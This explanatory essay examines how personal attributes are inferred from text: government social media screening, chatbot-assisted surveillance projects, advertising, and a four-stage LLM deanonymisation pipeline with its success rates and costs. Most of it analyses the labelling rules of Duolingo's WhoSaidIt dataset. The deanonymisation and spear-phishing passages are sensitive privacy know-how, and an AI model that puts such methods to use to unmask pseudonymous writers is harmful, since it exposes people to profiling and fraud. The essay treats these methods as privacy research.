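CBP has also bought software that infers something about writers from their words. 404 Media obtained documents in 2023 showing that the agency had spent millions of dollars on products from Fivecast, a company that uses AI to detect "sentiment and emotion" in online posts. CBP said it was examining travellers who it believed might threaten public safety, national security or lawful trade. *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*, from the same outlet, describes more recent documents that list a Fivecast product for collecting public posts and picking out "risks and threats against the homeland". These purchases are not evidence that an emotion score decided any traveller's case.

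Other decisions required no inference about the writer. According to the unions, the State Department revoked six people's visas on 14 October 2025 and published examples of the remarks that prompted the revocations. Green card applications involve more interpretation. The unions describe instructions, issued under guidance from March 2026, that give immigration officers examples of antisemitic and anti-American activity to weigh heavily against an applicant. One example is a post showing a map of Israel with the country's name crossed out and replaced with "Palestine". An officer following this instruction infers an attribute of the author from a single post, much as a hand-written classification rule would. Applicants who posted such a map years ago could not have known the rule.

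U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles these applications, reported 12,502 individual social media checks in fiscal 2025. The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) extended the department's review of applicants' online presence to foreign journalists and to professionals covered by the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, starting on 1 October 2026. The review already covered students, exchange visitors, many skilled workers and the fiancés of Americans. The department instructs the newly included applicants to make all their social media profiles public, which makes the text very easy to collect. The announcement doesn't mention AI.

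The unions say members have deleted accounts, stopped posting and withdrawn from union activity, and that some citizens keep quiet to protect relatives who aren't citizens. The U.S. Attorney's Office replies that the unions offer only aggregated surveys and short descriptions of anonymous members. If the unions are right, people change what they write when they think software might draw inferences from it, whether or not any software reads it.

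### Accounts that sought monitoring tools

AI companies can sometimes see attempts to build surveillance systems because the people involved ask a chatbot for help. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that the company banned because they appeared to have links to Chinese government entities. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would supposedly scan six platforms, including X, Reddit and TikTok, for what the user called extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. An earlier group of banned accounts had written sales pitches for a "social media listening tool". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"*, the group's operators claimed to have used it to send real-time reports about protests in the West.

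A tool of this kind would have to classify posts, and could then classify the people who wrote them. But text inference was at most part of the plan. The user who promoted the probe didn't use ChatGPT to monitor anyone, and OpenAI couldn't verify that a government body had ever used the probe. OpenAI also describes its findings as a limited snapshot, more consistent with individuals using ChatGPT than with an institution adopting it.

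Another user wanted help with a proposal for a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The system would have compared transport bookings with police records, so it wouldn't have required analysing anyone's writing. Two more users wanted to identify particular people, namely those who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government and those who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't include the answers.

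### Advertising and the market for new parents

Chatbot users describe their plans and problems in far more detail than they would type into a search engine, which makes their conversations valuable to advertisers. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* that OpenAI and other providers have introduced adverts based on the context of a conversation. In most countries, Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI assistant since December 2025 to choose which adverts and posts to show them. The company gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and may then see adverts for hiking boots.

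These systems use the text, but they don't necessarily infer an attribute from it, because matching an advert to a topic requires no conclusion about the user. Someone who asks which pushchair fits into a small car can get an advert for pushchairs from a system that has no label for parents. But if the advertiser knows that its advert appeared only in conversations about pushchairs, it can record everyone who clicks on it as a probable parent.

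Companies were paying for that kind of record long before chatbots. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Bounty, a club for pregnant women and new parents, £400,000. Bounty had shared about 34 million records on more than 14 million people with 39 organisations, including credit reference and marketing companies, without telling people clearly enough that it would do so. The records could include a baby's sex and date of birth. Parents had given Bounty the information themselves, some of them on a maternity ward, so nothing was inferred from text. But the case shows how much demand there is for lists of new parents, and a company that could infer parenthood from forum posts could compile one without getting anyone to sign up.

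### Persuasion and hiring

Personality is of most interest to people who want to persuade. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports on Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.5 million people. In one, extraverts and introverts saw different adverts for the same beauty retailer. Adverts matched to the viewer's personality produced up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software chooses which members of an audience see an advert, so the groups may have differed in more than personality.

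The researchers selected audiences by the pages people had "liked", not by analysing their writing, but text could be used in the same way. Even weak predictions of personality might be good enough for an advertiser, who only needs slightly better results on average.

Fraudsters want details about a particular person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which LLM agents built profiles of people from public information and wrote spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient. The profiles were comprehensive for 88% of the targets, and the emails drew about as many clicks as those written by human experts. The agents used personal information to persuade people, though tailoring a message to someone's circumstances is a different technique from tailoring it to their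 personality.

The clearest evidence of a hiring penalty for parents comes from an experiment in which employers, without any software, inferred parenthood from one line of a CV. For *Getting a Job: Is There a Motherhood Penalty?*, Correll, Benard and Paik (2007) sent employers pairs of applications from equally qualified invented people, with one application in each pair mentioning work for a parent-teacher association. Employers called back the childless women about twice as often as the mothers, while fathers suffered no such disadvantage.

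An LLM that screens applications could make the same inference, and could also draw it from an applicant's old posts, which few employers have time to read. *Personal information inference from voice recordings* (Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that companies already sell tools that assess job applicants by analysing their voices. Inferring parenthood automatically from text could therefore add to a known form of discrimination, and the experiment shows how some employers would use the result.

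### Putting a name to a pseudonym

An employer or immigration officer can do little with a list of usernames until someone links the accounts to named people, a step called deanonymisation. Lermen and colleagues tested whether LLM agents, models that can search the web and choose their own next steps, could do this without human help.

The researchers needed people whose identities they could check, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. An LLM summarised each user's posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts. It removed names, handles and personal links, but kept institutions, demographic details and interests. The agent then tried to identify the person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and nearly always abstained in the rest. When it gave a name, it was right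 90% of the time. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

The researchers note that these profiles were much easier to identify than most. People who link a forum account to their CV aren't trying to hide, and they probably write about their work more freely than a whistleblower would. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified 25% to 52% of the users, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were correct. It also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interviews about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with some personal details removed. The scientists really were anonymous, so the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and couldn't be sure of them.

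The agent's web searches made it hard to tell how much the model itself contributed, so the researchers built a separate system with four stages. In the extract stage, a model summarizes details from a person's posts, such as demographics, interests and incidental disclosures. The search stage finds the most similar summaries in a large pool of candidates. In the reason stage, a model examines the closest candidates and selects one or none. The calibrate stage estimates how likely each match is to be right, so that an attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

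They used this system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 from Hacker News. With the threshold set so that 99% of proposed matches were right, search alone found 4.4% of the people, and search plus the reasoning stage found 45.1%. An older statistical method, which compared lists of features such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

Attributes like gender and age help identify people because they can be combined with others. Gender alone rules out only about half the candidates, but Lermen and colleagues cite Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Tastes also identify people better in combination. Lermen's team split the comments of nearly 10,000 Reddit users into two profiles each, one from a general film forum and one from more specialised ones, and tried to match the halves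 using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

All these figures assume that there is a match to find. An attacker usually can't know whether a pseudonymous writer is among the candidates at all. If π is the share of writers who are, then

Precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

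where *T* is the share of findable writers whom the attacker names correctly, *M* is the share of findable writers whom the attacker confuses with someone else, and *F* is the share of the remaining writers to whom the attacker gives a name anyway. Suppose *T* is 0.5, and *M* and *F* are both 0.05. If every writer is findable, 91% of the names are right. If only one in ten is findable, the figure drops to 50%, and nine out of every ten wrong names belong to writers who weren't in the pool.

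A careful attacker can avoid many of these errors by giving a name only when the match is very strong. Lermen and colleagues estimated the effect on Reddit histories they had split in two by date. Even when only one user in 10,000 had a match, the attack found about 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. The estimate is noisy when matches are so rare, but it suggests that a large pool of strangers protects most people and leaves a few exposed.

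### When an investigation costs a few dollars

Skilled investigators could always do this. A detective with a free afternoon could read a person's posts, note the employer and the town, and search for somebody who fits. Lermen and colleagues accept that their system relies on signals a good investigator would recognise, and they don't argue that LLMs detect anything a person can't.

They argue that the cost has changed. Attempts on 10,000 accounts at $1 to $4 each would cost $10,000 to $40,000. An investigator who needed three hours per account would take 30,000 hours, or roughly 15 years of full-time work. Staab and colleagues estimated a similar gap for inferring attributes alone.

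Investigations used to be expensive, which protected people whom nobody had a particular reason to investigate. DHS could compile its reports on the five students because it already had their names. With cheap inference, an agency or a company can start with everyone who posts, infer an attribute, and look up the names of the people who appear to have it. A stalker who could never have paid a detective can do the same for a few dollars.

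The objection still holds for some people, such as a prominent dissident, because LLMs add little to the danger for someone a government was already willing to spend months on. LLMs also don't reduce the work in every step. If officers review each result, as DHS says they do, their time limits how many people an agency can act against. Their review also guards against wrong matches, but an agency that wants to make full use of automated inference will be tempted to shorten it.

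### Inference without disclosure

People who fill in a form know what they are revealing and who is asking, and they can leave a box empty or lie. They don't get that chance when an attribute is inferred, and many don't expect the inference. Kröger and colleagues surveyed 683 internet users in the UK and found that 42.5% had never thought about personal information being inferred from voice recordings. Only 18.7% were at least somewhat aware that a recording can reveal something about the speaker's health. That survey was about voices, but Wang and Feamster's participants were also poor at anticipating what a text reveals.

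Agreeing to let a company store a conversation is also different from agreeing to every conclusion it might draw. Monteiro and colleagues studied this difference with 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Their software extracted facts from each person's exported chat history and generated inferences about identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. The participants rated 215 of these inferences. They chose about half themselves, and the software selected the rest because it had classified them as sensitive.

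The participants reacted with more curiosity than distress. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average comfort was about 4, and after the session they rated themselves 4.33 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset". One compared the experience to reading a journal. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. Fifteen participants asked how the system could have made its inferences. One woman, reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." In the researchers' statistical model, surprise affected comfort separately from intrusiveness, which supports the view that the lack of notice is itself a harm.

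Participants didn't always welcome accurate inferences. They judged 166 of the 215 inferences accurate, but considered 23 of those not useful for the system to know. Fifteen accurate inferences made them uncomfortable, including one about gender identity that a participant found especially worrying in the current political climate.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on a user's behalf. Several participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with anyone else. Participants were less comfortable with inferences about their relationships (3.11 for the platform and 2.09 for advertisers) than with inferences about their interests.

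The participants were a small group who knew AI well, and the software's inferences had no consequences for them. The researchers didn't ask about employers or immigration officers. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers than with the platform, so they would probably have been even less comfortable with someone who could refuse them a job or a visa.

Wrong inferences caused discomfort too. Twenty-two of the 215 were both inaccurate and unwelcome, and participants wanted to correct or delete them. They could do so only because the researchers had shown them the inferences and the messages behind them. A person on a broker's list or in an officer's search results gets no such chance, and a false label can harm that person as much as a true one. Some of the errors had a simple cause. For example, one participant pasted a job description into ChatGPT while applying for the post,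 and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about the applicant.

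## How labels limited to textual evidence are written

Software that looks for facts about a person can mistake a job description they pasted for a description of themselves. Annotators can avoid that mistake by labelling only what a text shows about its speaker, regardless of who wrote it. Whether they do so depends on their label schema, the set of labels they may assign and the rules for assigning them.

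### Labels that follow the person

In *SOBR*, Emmery, Miotto and colleagues (2024) labelled 235 million Reddit posts with facts about their writers. Reddit users who tell a personal story often give their gender and age in brackets, as in "When I (F34) went...". The researchers searched for this pattern, worked out a year of birth from the age and the date of the post, and copied the gender and birth year to the same user's other posts over two years. A comment about a football match can carry the label "female" because its author wrote "(F34)" in another forum months earlier. The personality labels came from the Myers-Briggs types that some users display beside their names.

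These labels describe the author and don't depend on what any single post shows. Emmery and colleagues deleted the bracketed self-reports before training their classifiers, because a classifier could use "(F34)" to predict gender without learning anything about style. The classifiers then had to predict gender from posts without the clearest evidence. An annotator using a schema limited to textual evidence would label the sentence containing "(F34)" but not the football comment.

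A dataset built only from outright statements can still label authors. RedDust, the Reddit dataset that includes family status, uses high-precision patterns to find self-disclosures, and *SPARC* puts its size at more than 300,000 users. Someone annotating single sentences would accept many of the same statements as evidence, but RedDust attaches the label to the user, so it still applies when that user writes about something else.

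Personality labels usually come from outside the text. For *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), researchers interviewed 555 American adults who were adjusting to events such as illness or stress at work. In the same session, the participants filled in a ten-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits. The 518 valid sets of scores served as the correct answers, whatever each person had said in the interview. WhoSaidIt's only personality label, "serious", depends instead on whether the sentence is about something like death or crime, so a cheerful character who reads out a sad news item would be labelled "serious".

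### Nine yes-or-no labels

A task-limited label serves one stated task, and annotators assign it using only cues in the text. Duolingo's task is to keep its characters consistent with the lines they speak, and Gao and colleagues defined nine labels for it.

| Label | When a text earns it |
|---|---|
| male | The speaker self-identifies as male |
| female | The speaker self-identifies as female |
| child | The speaker is a child or teenager |
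| adult | The speaker is an adult, or the sentence has "adult" themes such as drinking alcohol or coffee |
| elderly | The speaker is elderly or a grandparent |
| parent | The speaker has children, by statement or implication, and nothing shows that the speaker is elderly or a grandparent |
| meat-eater | The speaker eats meat, poultry, seafood or eggs |
| vegetarian | The sentence states or implies that the speaker is vegetarian |
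| serious | The sentence has a serious or negative theme, such as death, illness, crime or sadness |

Annotators decide on each label separately and record a 1 or a 0, so a text can have several labels or none. Under the definitions, a text labeled "parent" or "elderly" is also labeled "adult", and no text may be labeled both "male" and "female" or both "meat-eater" and "vegetarian".

A 0 means only that the text doesn't meet the rule for that label. A 0 for "male" is not evidence that the speaker is a woman, and most texts have a 0 for both genders. Of the 3,000 texts that Duolingo's annotators checked for gender under the final rules, 188 were labeled "male", 124 were labeled "female", and about 90% got neither label. The share with neither is probably higher in Duolingo's full collection, because the researchers drew these texts from a sample in which they had deliberately included more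 positive examples.

If a labeling scheme includes "unknown", the classifier also needs to be able to output it. Dinan and colleagues labeled gender as masculine, feminine, neutral or unknown, but their classifier could not output "unknown". When a speaker's gender was unknown, they labeled the training example masculine or feminine at random and switched the label between passes through the data, so that the model would learn to output both about equally often. Their classifier therefore has to give "Hello!" a label other than "unknown", while a WhoSaidIt classifier can answer no to both genders.

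Several of the definitions make sense only for Duolingo's task. Every grandmother is a parent, but "My grandchildren are playing" isn't labeled "parent", presumably because Duolingo wants to give the line to an old character rather than a young mother. "Adult" and "serious" can describe the topic of a sentence without showing anything about its speaker. A child could say "Grandpa is drinking coffee", but the sentence might still be labeled "adult" because of its theme.

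All the texts are short pieces of fiction, which Duolingo pairs with fictional characters or people in stock images. The speaker of "I'm a vegetarian, like my mother" does not exist, so nobody could check whether they are a vegetarian.

### What counts as evidence

The short definitions leave many cases undecided, so each label also has a written rule, called a rationale, with examples and exceptions. Gao and colleagues warn users of the dataset that these rules may go beyond the definitions.

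The rules require a specific cue about the speaker for a gender label. "My wife is smart" is labeled "adult" but not "male", because women can have wives too. Some of Duolingo's earlier annotators had inferred the speaker's gender from the partner's. The revised rules forbid this unless the text or its context explicitly supports it.

Grammar can be evidence of gender. The French sentence "Je suis végétarienne, comme ma mère" supports the label "female" because the adjective has a feminine ending, whereas its English translation would support only "vegetarian". *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) gives an Italian example. A woman who says "I've never been there" uses the form "stata" and a man uses "stato", so anyone translating the sentence into Italian has to choose. The paper found that automatic systems tend to choose the masculine.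 A machine translation could therefore be labelled "male" even though the original gave no hint of the speaker's gender.

The cue must also be about the speaker. Gao and colleagues count it as an error when a model assigns "parent" because a sentence mentions somebody else's "mom". But their rule for "meat-eater" is far looser about third parties. "They had sashimi yesterday" qualifies for the label, and in the final prompt for LLMs so do "My friend had pork" and "Cats eat fish". The rule is looser because, in this task, "meat-eater" comes close to meaning that a line shouldn't be given to a vegetarian. An early version of the prompt asked the model to find sentences unsuitable for vegans, and to choose 1 in unclear cases to protect vegetarian users.

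Questions can also count as evidence. "Do you like hot pot?" is labeled "meat-eater", and "Is this pizza vegetarian?" is labeled "vegetarian", although someone ordering for a friend might ask either. Neutral descriptions are treated inconsistently. "This is a vegetarian restaurant" is no longer labeled "vegetarian", but "That is a hotdog shop" still counts as evidence under the prompt for "meat-eater".

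A negative statement often implies a positive one. "I don't eat raw fish" suggests that the speaker eats cooked fish, so it is labeled "meat-eater". "I don't eat eggs" is not, because the rule treats it as a rejection of animal products. The same reasoning leads to the odd result that "I seldom go fishing" gets the label but "I never go fishing" does not.

Labels describe the speaker at the moment of speaking, so tense matters. Annotators had to decide how to label "I was vegetarian 10 years ago", which describes a past habit and suggests that it has ended. A single past meal is different, since people who had sashimi yesterday presumably still eat fish. Annotators also needed a rule for sentence fragments. "Best sushi shop" is labeled "meat-eater" because "best" expresses a preference, but "meat shop" doesn't get that label.

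Annotators assign every label from the text alone, but they need a specific cue to assign a gender and only a very weak one to assign "meat-eater". This suits the app, where giving a vegetarian character a line about a steak dinner is a worse mistake than withholding a harmless line. However, "meat-eater" is a much less reliable description of the speaker than "female".

### Five sentences under both schemas

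Suppose a 34-year-old woman posts the five sentences below on a forum. She is married, has a son and doesn't eat meat or fish, and she has reported all this in a survey. The middle column gives the labels under WhoSaidIt's rules, and the last column repeats her survey answers for every post, as Emmery and colleagues did with gender and age.

| Sentence | Task-limited labels | Author-level labels |
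|---|---|---|
| "The bus is late again." | none | female, 34, parent, vegetarian |
| "My husband burned the toast." | adult | female, 34, parent, vegetarian |
| "As his mother, I signed the form." | female, parent, adult | female, 34, parent, vegetarian |
| "Her mum drives a red car." | none | female, 34, parent, vegetarian |
| "I don't like salmon." | meat-eater | female, 34, parent, vegetarian |

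The author-level labels are true of her in every row, but they don't distinguish one sentence from another. If Duolingo used them, it would give the line about the bus only to vegetarian mothers in their thirties, although anyone could say it. (It doesn't earn "serious" either, since a mild complaint isn't enough.)

The task-limited label on the salmon sentence follows the rule but is wrong about the woman. Disliking salmon suggests that a speaker eats other fish, but she eats none. An annotator who never meets her can't know this, and Duolingo doesn't need to know it to choose a character for the line.

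If a childless man of 26 had written the same five sentences for a language course, every entry in the last column would change, but the middle column would stay the same.

### How Duolingo made the rules

Duolingo began with about 195,000 short texts in 22 languages. Native or proficient speakers had labelled them over a long period, using instructions hardly more detailed than the definitions in the table of nine labels. Their labels were inconsistent across languages. Most texts had been checked for only some of the labels and had no decision on the rest.

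Gao and colleagues didn't think anyone could foresee every way in which a speaker might reveal an attribute, so they derived their labelling rules from texts that were already labelled. For each label and language, they sampled up to 50 texts with the label and up to 50 without it. An expert gave these to GPT-4o, asked it to summarise the patterns that separated the two groups, and followed up with questions about unclear cases. Language experts treated the model's answers as suggestions, reviewed them, and wrote a single set of rules for all languages.

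The rule for "adult", for example, originally covered subjects such as alcohol, caffeine, spouses and anything unsuitable for children. The experts extended it to professional, financial and civic responsibilities, and added exceptions to stop annotators from applying it too widely.

Shared rules have to override some local judgments. Legal drinking ages vary, for example, but the label must mean roughly the same thing in every language. Gao and colleagues resolved such conflicts by following the average pattern across languages, so they sometimes changed labels that had made sense to the original annotator.

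Relabelling all 195,000 texts would have cost too much, so the team looked for the ones most likely to be mislabelled or unclear. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label texts using prompts based on the new rules, then compared its labels with the old ones. In 11 of the languages, they selected about two texts where the labels differed for every one where they matched.

One trained annotator per language relabelled the selected texts without seeing the model's answers. The annotators labelled gender, age and parenthood in one batch and diet and seriousness in another, and flagged borderline cases for the team to discuss. Recurring cases led to new clauses in the rules, including those on negation, tense and questions. A senior expert then checked random samples and some of the remaining disagreements between annotator and model, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against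 it. This produced 3,000 texts labelled for gender, age and parenthood, and 2,362 labelled for diet and seriousness.

LLMs still influenced the outcome. One helped find the patterns behind the rules, and another helped choose which texts people would re-examine. If Claude and the original annotators had made the same mistake about a sentence, it was less likely to be re-examined.

### The case that the labels capture evidence and not identity

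Gao and colleagues accept that people could misuse this kind of technique for profiling or surveillance, but argue that their labels are different because they capture "task-specific textual evidence rather than latent identity inferences". This argument combines three claims, which should be assessed separately because a dataset can satisfy one and fail another.

The claim that the dataset contains no real people is the easiest to accept, since the texts are fictional. Nobody can look up a person in WhoSaidIt, and a wrong label on a fictional character doesn't harm anyone. But a dataset of fictional speakers can still be used for research on profiling. SynthPAI, whose people are also invented, was built to measure how well models infer personal attributes from someone's comments.

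Another claim is that the labels don't reveal hidden traits, because annotators assign them afterwards from cues in the text. The rules for gender mostly support this. The claim is weaker for "parent" and "vegetarian", which annotators may assign when the speaker only implies them, and weakest for "meat-eater", which they may assign to someone who has only asked the price of the chicken. In that case the annotator is inferring a habit the speaker hasn't stated, though the guess is harmless when the speaker is a cartoon character.

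Gao and colleagues also point out that their annotators and models see one short text at a time, without a user history, profile data, images or sound. A speaker's earlier mention of a son therefore can't affect the label on a later text about the bus. Participants in the PAN contests, in contrast, drew conclusions about a user from many posts. For the public part of the dataset, Gao and colleagues also drew 400 examples for each label independently and put them in nine separate files, so the entry for a text in the "female" file doesn't show whether it was also labeled "parent".

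Labels can be limited to textual evidence even when the writers are real people. *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (2024) describes a tool that warns people about their own posts. Its model marks the exact words in which a user discloses any of 17 kinds of information, such as the age and gender in "I (20F) had a fight with my boyfriend last night". One category is family, with the example "My brother (23M) fought my husband (30M) at a family dinner". Most of that sentence is about other people, but a user who wants to stay anonymous should know that it can identify them. The tool therefore needs a broader rule on third parties than Duolingo's gender labels do. The same marks would be just as useful to a stranger collecting disclosures, so the protection depends on who runs the tool.

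From these claims Gao and colleagues conclude that their dataset "is not practical for deanonymization, demographic profiling" or inferring other private information. This is well supported for the data itself, since the rows contain nobody to identify. But the way annotators wrote the labels doesn't show whether a model trained on the data could profile people. Gao and colleagues partly recognise this, advising against using such models to infer attributes of real individuals without evaluation in the language concerned and human review of ambiguous cases. Read literally, this advice sets conditions on profiling rather than ruling it out.

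### Earlier proposals

Researchers had been asking for more careful labels, especially for gender, well before WhoSaidIt. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, reviewed well-known studies and found that hardly any defined gender, and that many didn't explain how they had assigned it. Larson proposed four guidelines for researchers:

- State what "gender" means in the study.
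- Don't use it as a variable unless the research question requires it.
- Explain how each person or text got its label.
- Respect the difficulties people may have when asked to state their gender.

Larson discusses a 2010 study by Rao and colleagues, who found men and women on Twitter by starting from accounts connected with fraternities, sororities, and male and female hygiene products. They then trained software to predict gender from the users' tweets. Larson objects that this approach uses language both to assign gender and to predict it, so it can mostly confirm the researchers' expectations. WhoSaidIt is circular in the same way, since its labels and its classifiers both rely on textual cues. This is harmless as long as nobody presents the results as a discovery about how women and men write.

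Duolingo meets some of Larson's requirements. It needs gender for its task, and it has published the prompts for all nine labels and the full human guideline for "meat-eater". But Larson also wants researchers who apply a coding guide to report how well their annotators agree, and Duolingo couldn't measure this because it had one annotator per language.

Larson's advice on self-identification leads away from task-limited labels. Larson calls self-identification the "gold standard" for assigning gender because it respects people's right to say who they are. In a study of real people, this means asking them, which produces an author-level label. Duolingo has no participants to ask, and its definition of "female" applies the idea of self-identification to what a fictional speaker says in a single line.

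*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) distinguishes several meanings of "gender", which helps specify what a line of text can show. Grammatical gender is a matter of agreement, like the feminine ending of "végétarienne". Lexical gender is part of the meaning of a word such as "mother", whether or not the word refers to anyone. Referential gender exists only when the language used for a particular person marks that person's gender, as "she" does. Social gender consists of the roles and traits that society expects of men and women. Because of these expectations, many people picture a woman when they hear "My cousin is a librarian".

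These categories help explain WhoSaidIt's rules. "As his mother, I signed the form" gets the label "female" because "mother", a word with lexical gender, refers to the speaker. "Her mum drives a red car" contains a similar word, but it refers to someone else. "My husband burned the toast" gets no gender label because only a social expectation about who has husbands suggests that the speaker is a woman.

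Dinan and colleagues' distinction between speaking as, to and about a gender serves the same purpose, and they collected evidence that it matters. They asked annotators to rewrite lines of dialogue to make the gender very clear, and to rate how confident they were that others would see it. Many people would guess that someone who says "I just got back from football practice" is a man, but they couldn't be certain, since women play football too. On the rewritten lines, a classifier trained only on speakers' gender identified the speaker's gender correctly 78% of the time, but that of the person discussed only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. A classifier trained on the gender of the people discussed still got the speaker's gender right 68% of the time, so the separation isn't complete.

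Gaido and colleagues applied Larson's advice to real people. They wanted to translate TED talks into French and Italian with the correct gender endings, so they looked up the pronouns in 2,294 speakers' profiles on the TED website. They state that their labels represent the speakers' "accepted linguistic expression of gender rather than their gender identity". The labels are author-level because they come from a profile and apply to a person, but they cover only what a translator needs to know.

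### The objection to two gender labels

People who limit labels to textual evidence must still decide which labels should exist. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) criticise what scholars call the "folk understanding" of gender, in which a person's body makes them permanently either a man or a woman. They cite Devinney and colleagues' survey of 176 articles on gender bias in language software, more than 93% of which treated gender as binary. They worry that software built on these categories erases people who don't fit them, and may address or describe those people wrongly.

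Gao and colleagues reply that their schema simplifies a complex category. They write that when annotators could infer a gender from the released texts, it was always male or female, and that readers should not take this as a complete representation of gender. They add that most of the sentences have no gender label.

Under WhoSaidIt's rules, "The bus is late again" gets a 0 for "male" and a 0 for "female". This is a good answer, since an author-level schema with two options would have forced a choice. But "I'm nonbinary" would get the same two zeros, even though it states the speaker's gender as plainly as "We are boys" does. If annotators are supposed to record the evidence in a text, the schema makes them discard some of it.

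Other researchers have also struggled to label gender beyond male and female. Dinan and colleagues put nonbinary characters in their "neutral" category along with things that have no gender, such as a magic tree. Gaido and colleagues left out the few TED speakers who use "they", partly because the reference translations handled them inconsistently. Larson gave participants an open text box, received eight descriptions of gender, and grouped them under the deliberately artificial names "Gender F" and "Gender M". The result was still binary, as Larson admits, but readers could see how the descriptions had been grouped.

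Duolingo could add a tenth yes-or-no label without changing the existing nine, because annotators decide on each one separately. Finding enough examples would be harder, and applying the label automatically might be too. Hafner and colleagues measured how strongly 16 language models, including versions of Llama and GPT, linked various words to sex characteristics such as testosterone. Some of the models linked words such as "nonbinary" and "genderqueer" to these characteristics more weakly than they linked random nouns unrelated to people. The researchers interpret this as a sign that these models had no meaningful representation of the words.

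## How closely annotators and models keep to the evidence

### Label names and definitions

The "serious" label in WhoSaidIt depends on a sentence's theme, as "adult" sometimes does, so a count of "serious" speakers is a count of sentences on grim subjects. Duolingo lists the label under personality, so someone who saw only the name would take it for a judgement about the speaker's character. Neither definition does any harm in an app that only matches lines to characters, but the labels mislead anyone who uses them without reading the definitions.

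A label's name can also mislead a model. When Gao and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the short definition of "serious", it often missed unemotional sentences about political, medical, legal or safety matters. It seems to have relied on tone, which is closer to the everyday meaning of the word. The evidence is weak, though, because in 76% of cases Claude's stated reason was about the example in the prompt and not the sentence it had to label.

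The final prompt for "meat-eater" counts "5 minutes walk from the BBQ place" as evidence, and ends by telling the model to answer 1 if unsure. That is sensible for a content filter. Let *p* be the probability that a line's speaker eats meat, *w* the cost of withholding a harmless line from a vegetarian character, and *m* the cost of giving that character a line about steak. Assigning the label is the cheaper choice whenever

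*p* > *w* / (*w* + *m*).

If keeping the steak line is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one, a line should be labelled once its probability reaches 0.1. Duolingo has plenty of other lines, so it loses little by labelling the doubtful ones. But a reader who took the label to mean "this person eats meat" would be wrong for nine in ten lines at that threshold. For example, a forum user who gives directions to a barbecue restaurant may never eat there.

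### How far the new rules changed the labels

Gao and colleagues calculated kappa between the old labels and the revised ones. Kappa usually compares two annotators who follow the same rules, but the rules changed between these two rounds, so here it measures how far the revision changed the labels. A low value doesn't mean that two people following the new rules would disagree.

For "parent", kappa was 0.45 over all 11 languages, 1.00 in Japanese and 0.02 in English. The Japanese annotator changed none of the "parent" labels in the sample, while the old and new English labels matched hardly more often than they would by chance. The earlier English annotators may have understood "parent" differently, because their instructions were so brief. The Japanese labels were much less stable for "child", with a kappa of only 0.12.

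Kappa can also be low when most labels stay the same, an effect that *Measuring agreement among several raters* calls the kappa paradox. Suppose 3 of 100 texts get the label "parent" in each of two rounds, but only one text gets it both times. The labels match on 96 texts, but chance would produce 94.2% agreement, so kappa is 0.31. Duolingo's sampling, which favoured texts on which Claude and the old annotators disagreed, lowered the figures further. Across all 195,000 texts, the old labels would probably match the new rules much better.

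In an early test, a model labelled "male" only 56% of the texts that annotators had originally given that label, and "female" only 46%. Gao and colleagues trace the gap mainly to disagreement over whether a speaker's partner is evidence of the speaker's gender. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) reports that, in a sample with equal numbers of men and women, 87% of Twitter users who had written "my wife" were men and 93% of those who had written "my husband" were women. The researchers guessed users' gender from their first names. A "male" label on "My wife is smart" would therefore usually be right about a Twitter user, although the sentence alone doesn't support it.

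Gao and colleagues also scored the old labels against the new ones. Precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often around 0.5 and exceeded 0.8 only for "male" and "female". This suggests that annotators working through large batches often overlooked evidence but rarely assigned a label without any. For example, they missed "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!"), which a model caught.

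These figures don't fit the kappas for gender, which were 0.23 for "male" and 0.17 for "female". With 188 "male" texts among 3,000, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 would give a kappa of about 0.84. The two calculations may have handled missing old labels differently. The low kappas are good evidence that the gender labels changed a lot, but it is unclear how often the old annotators assigned them too freely or missed them.

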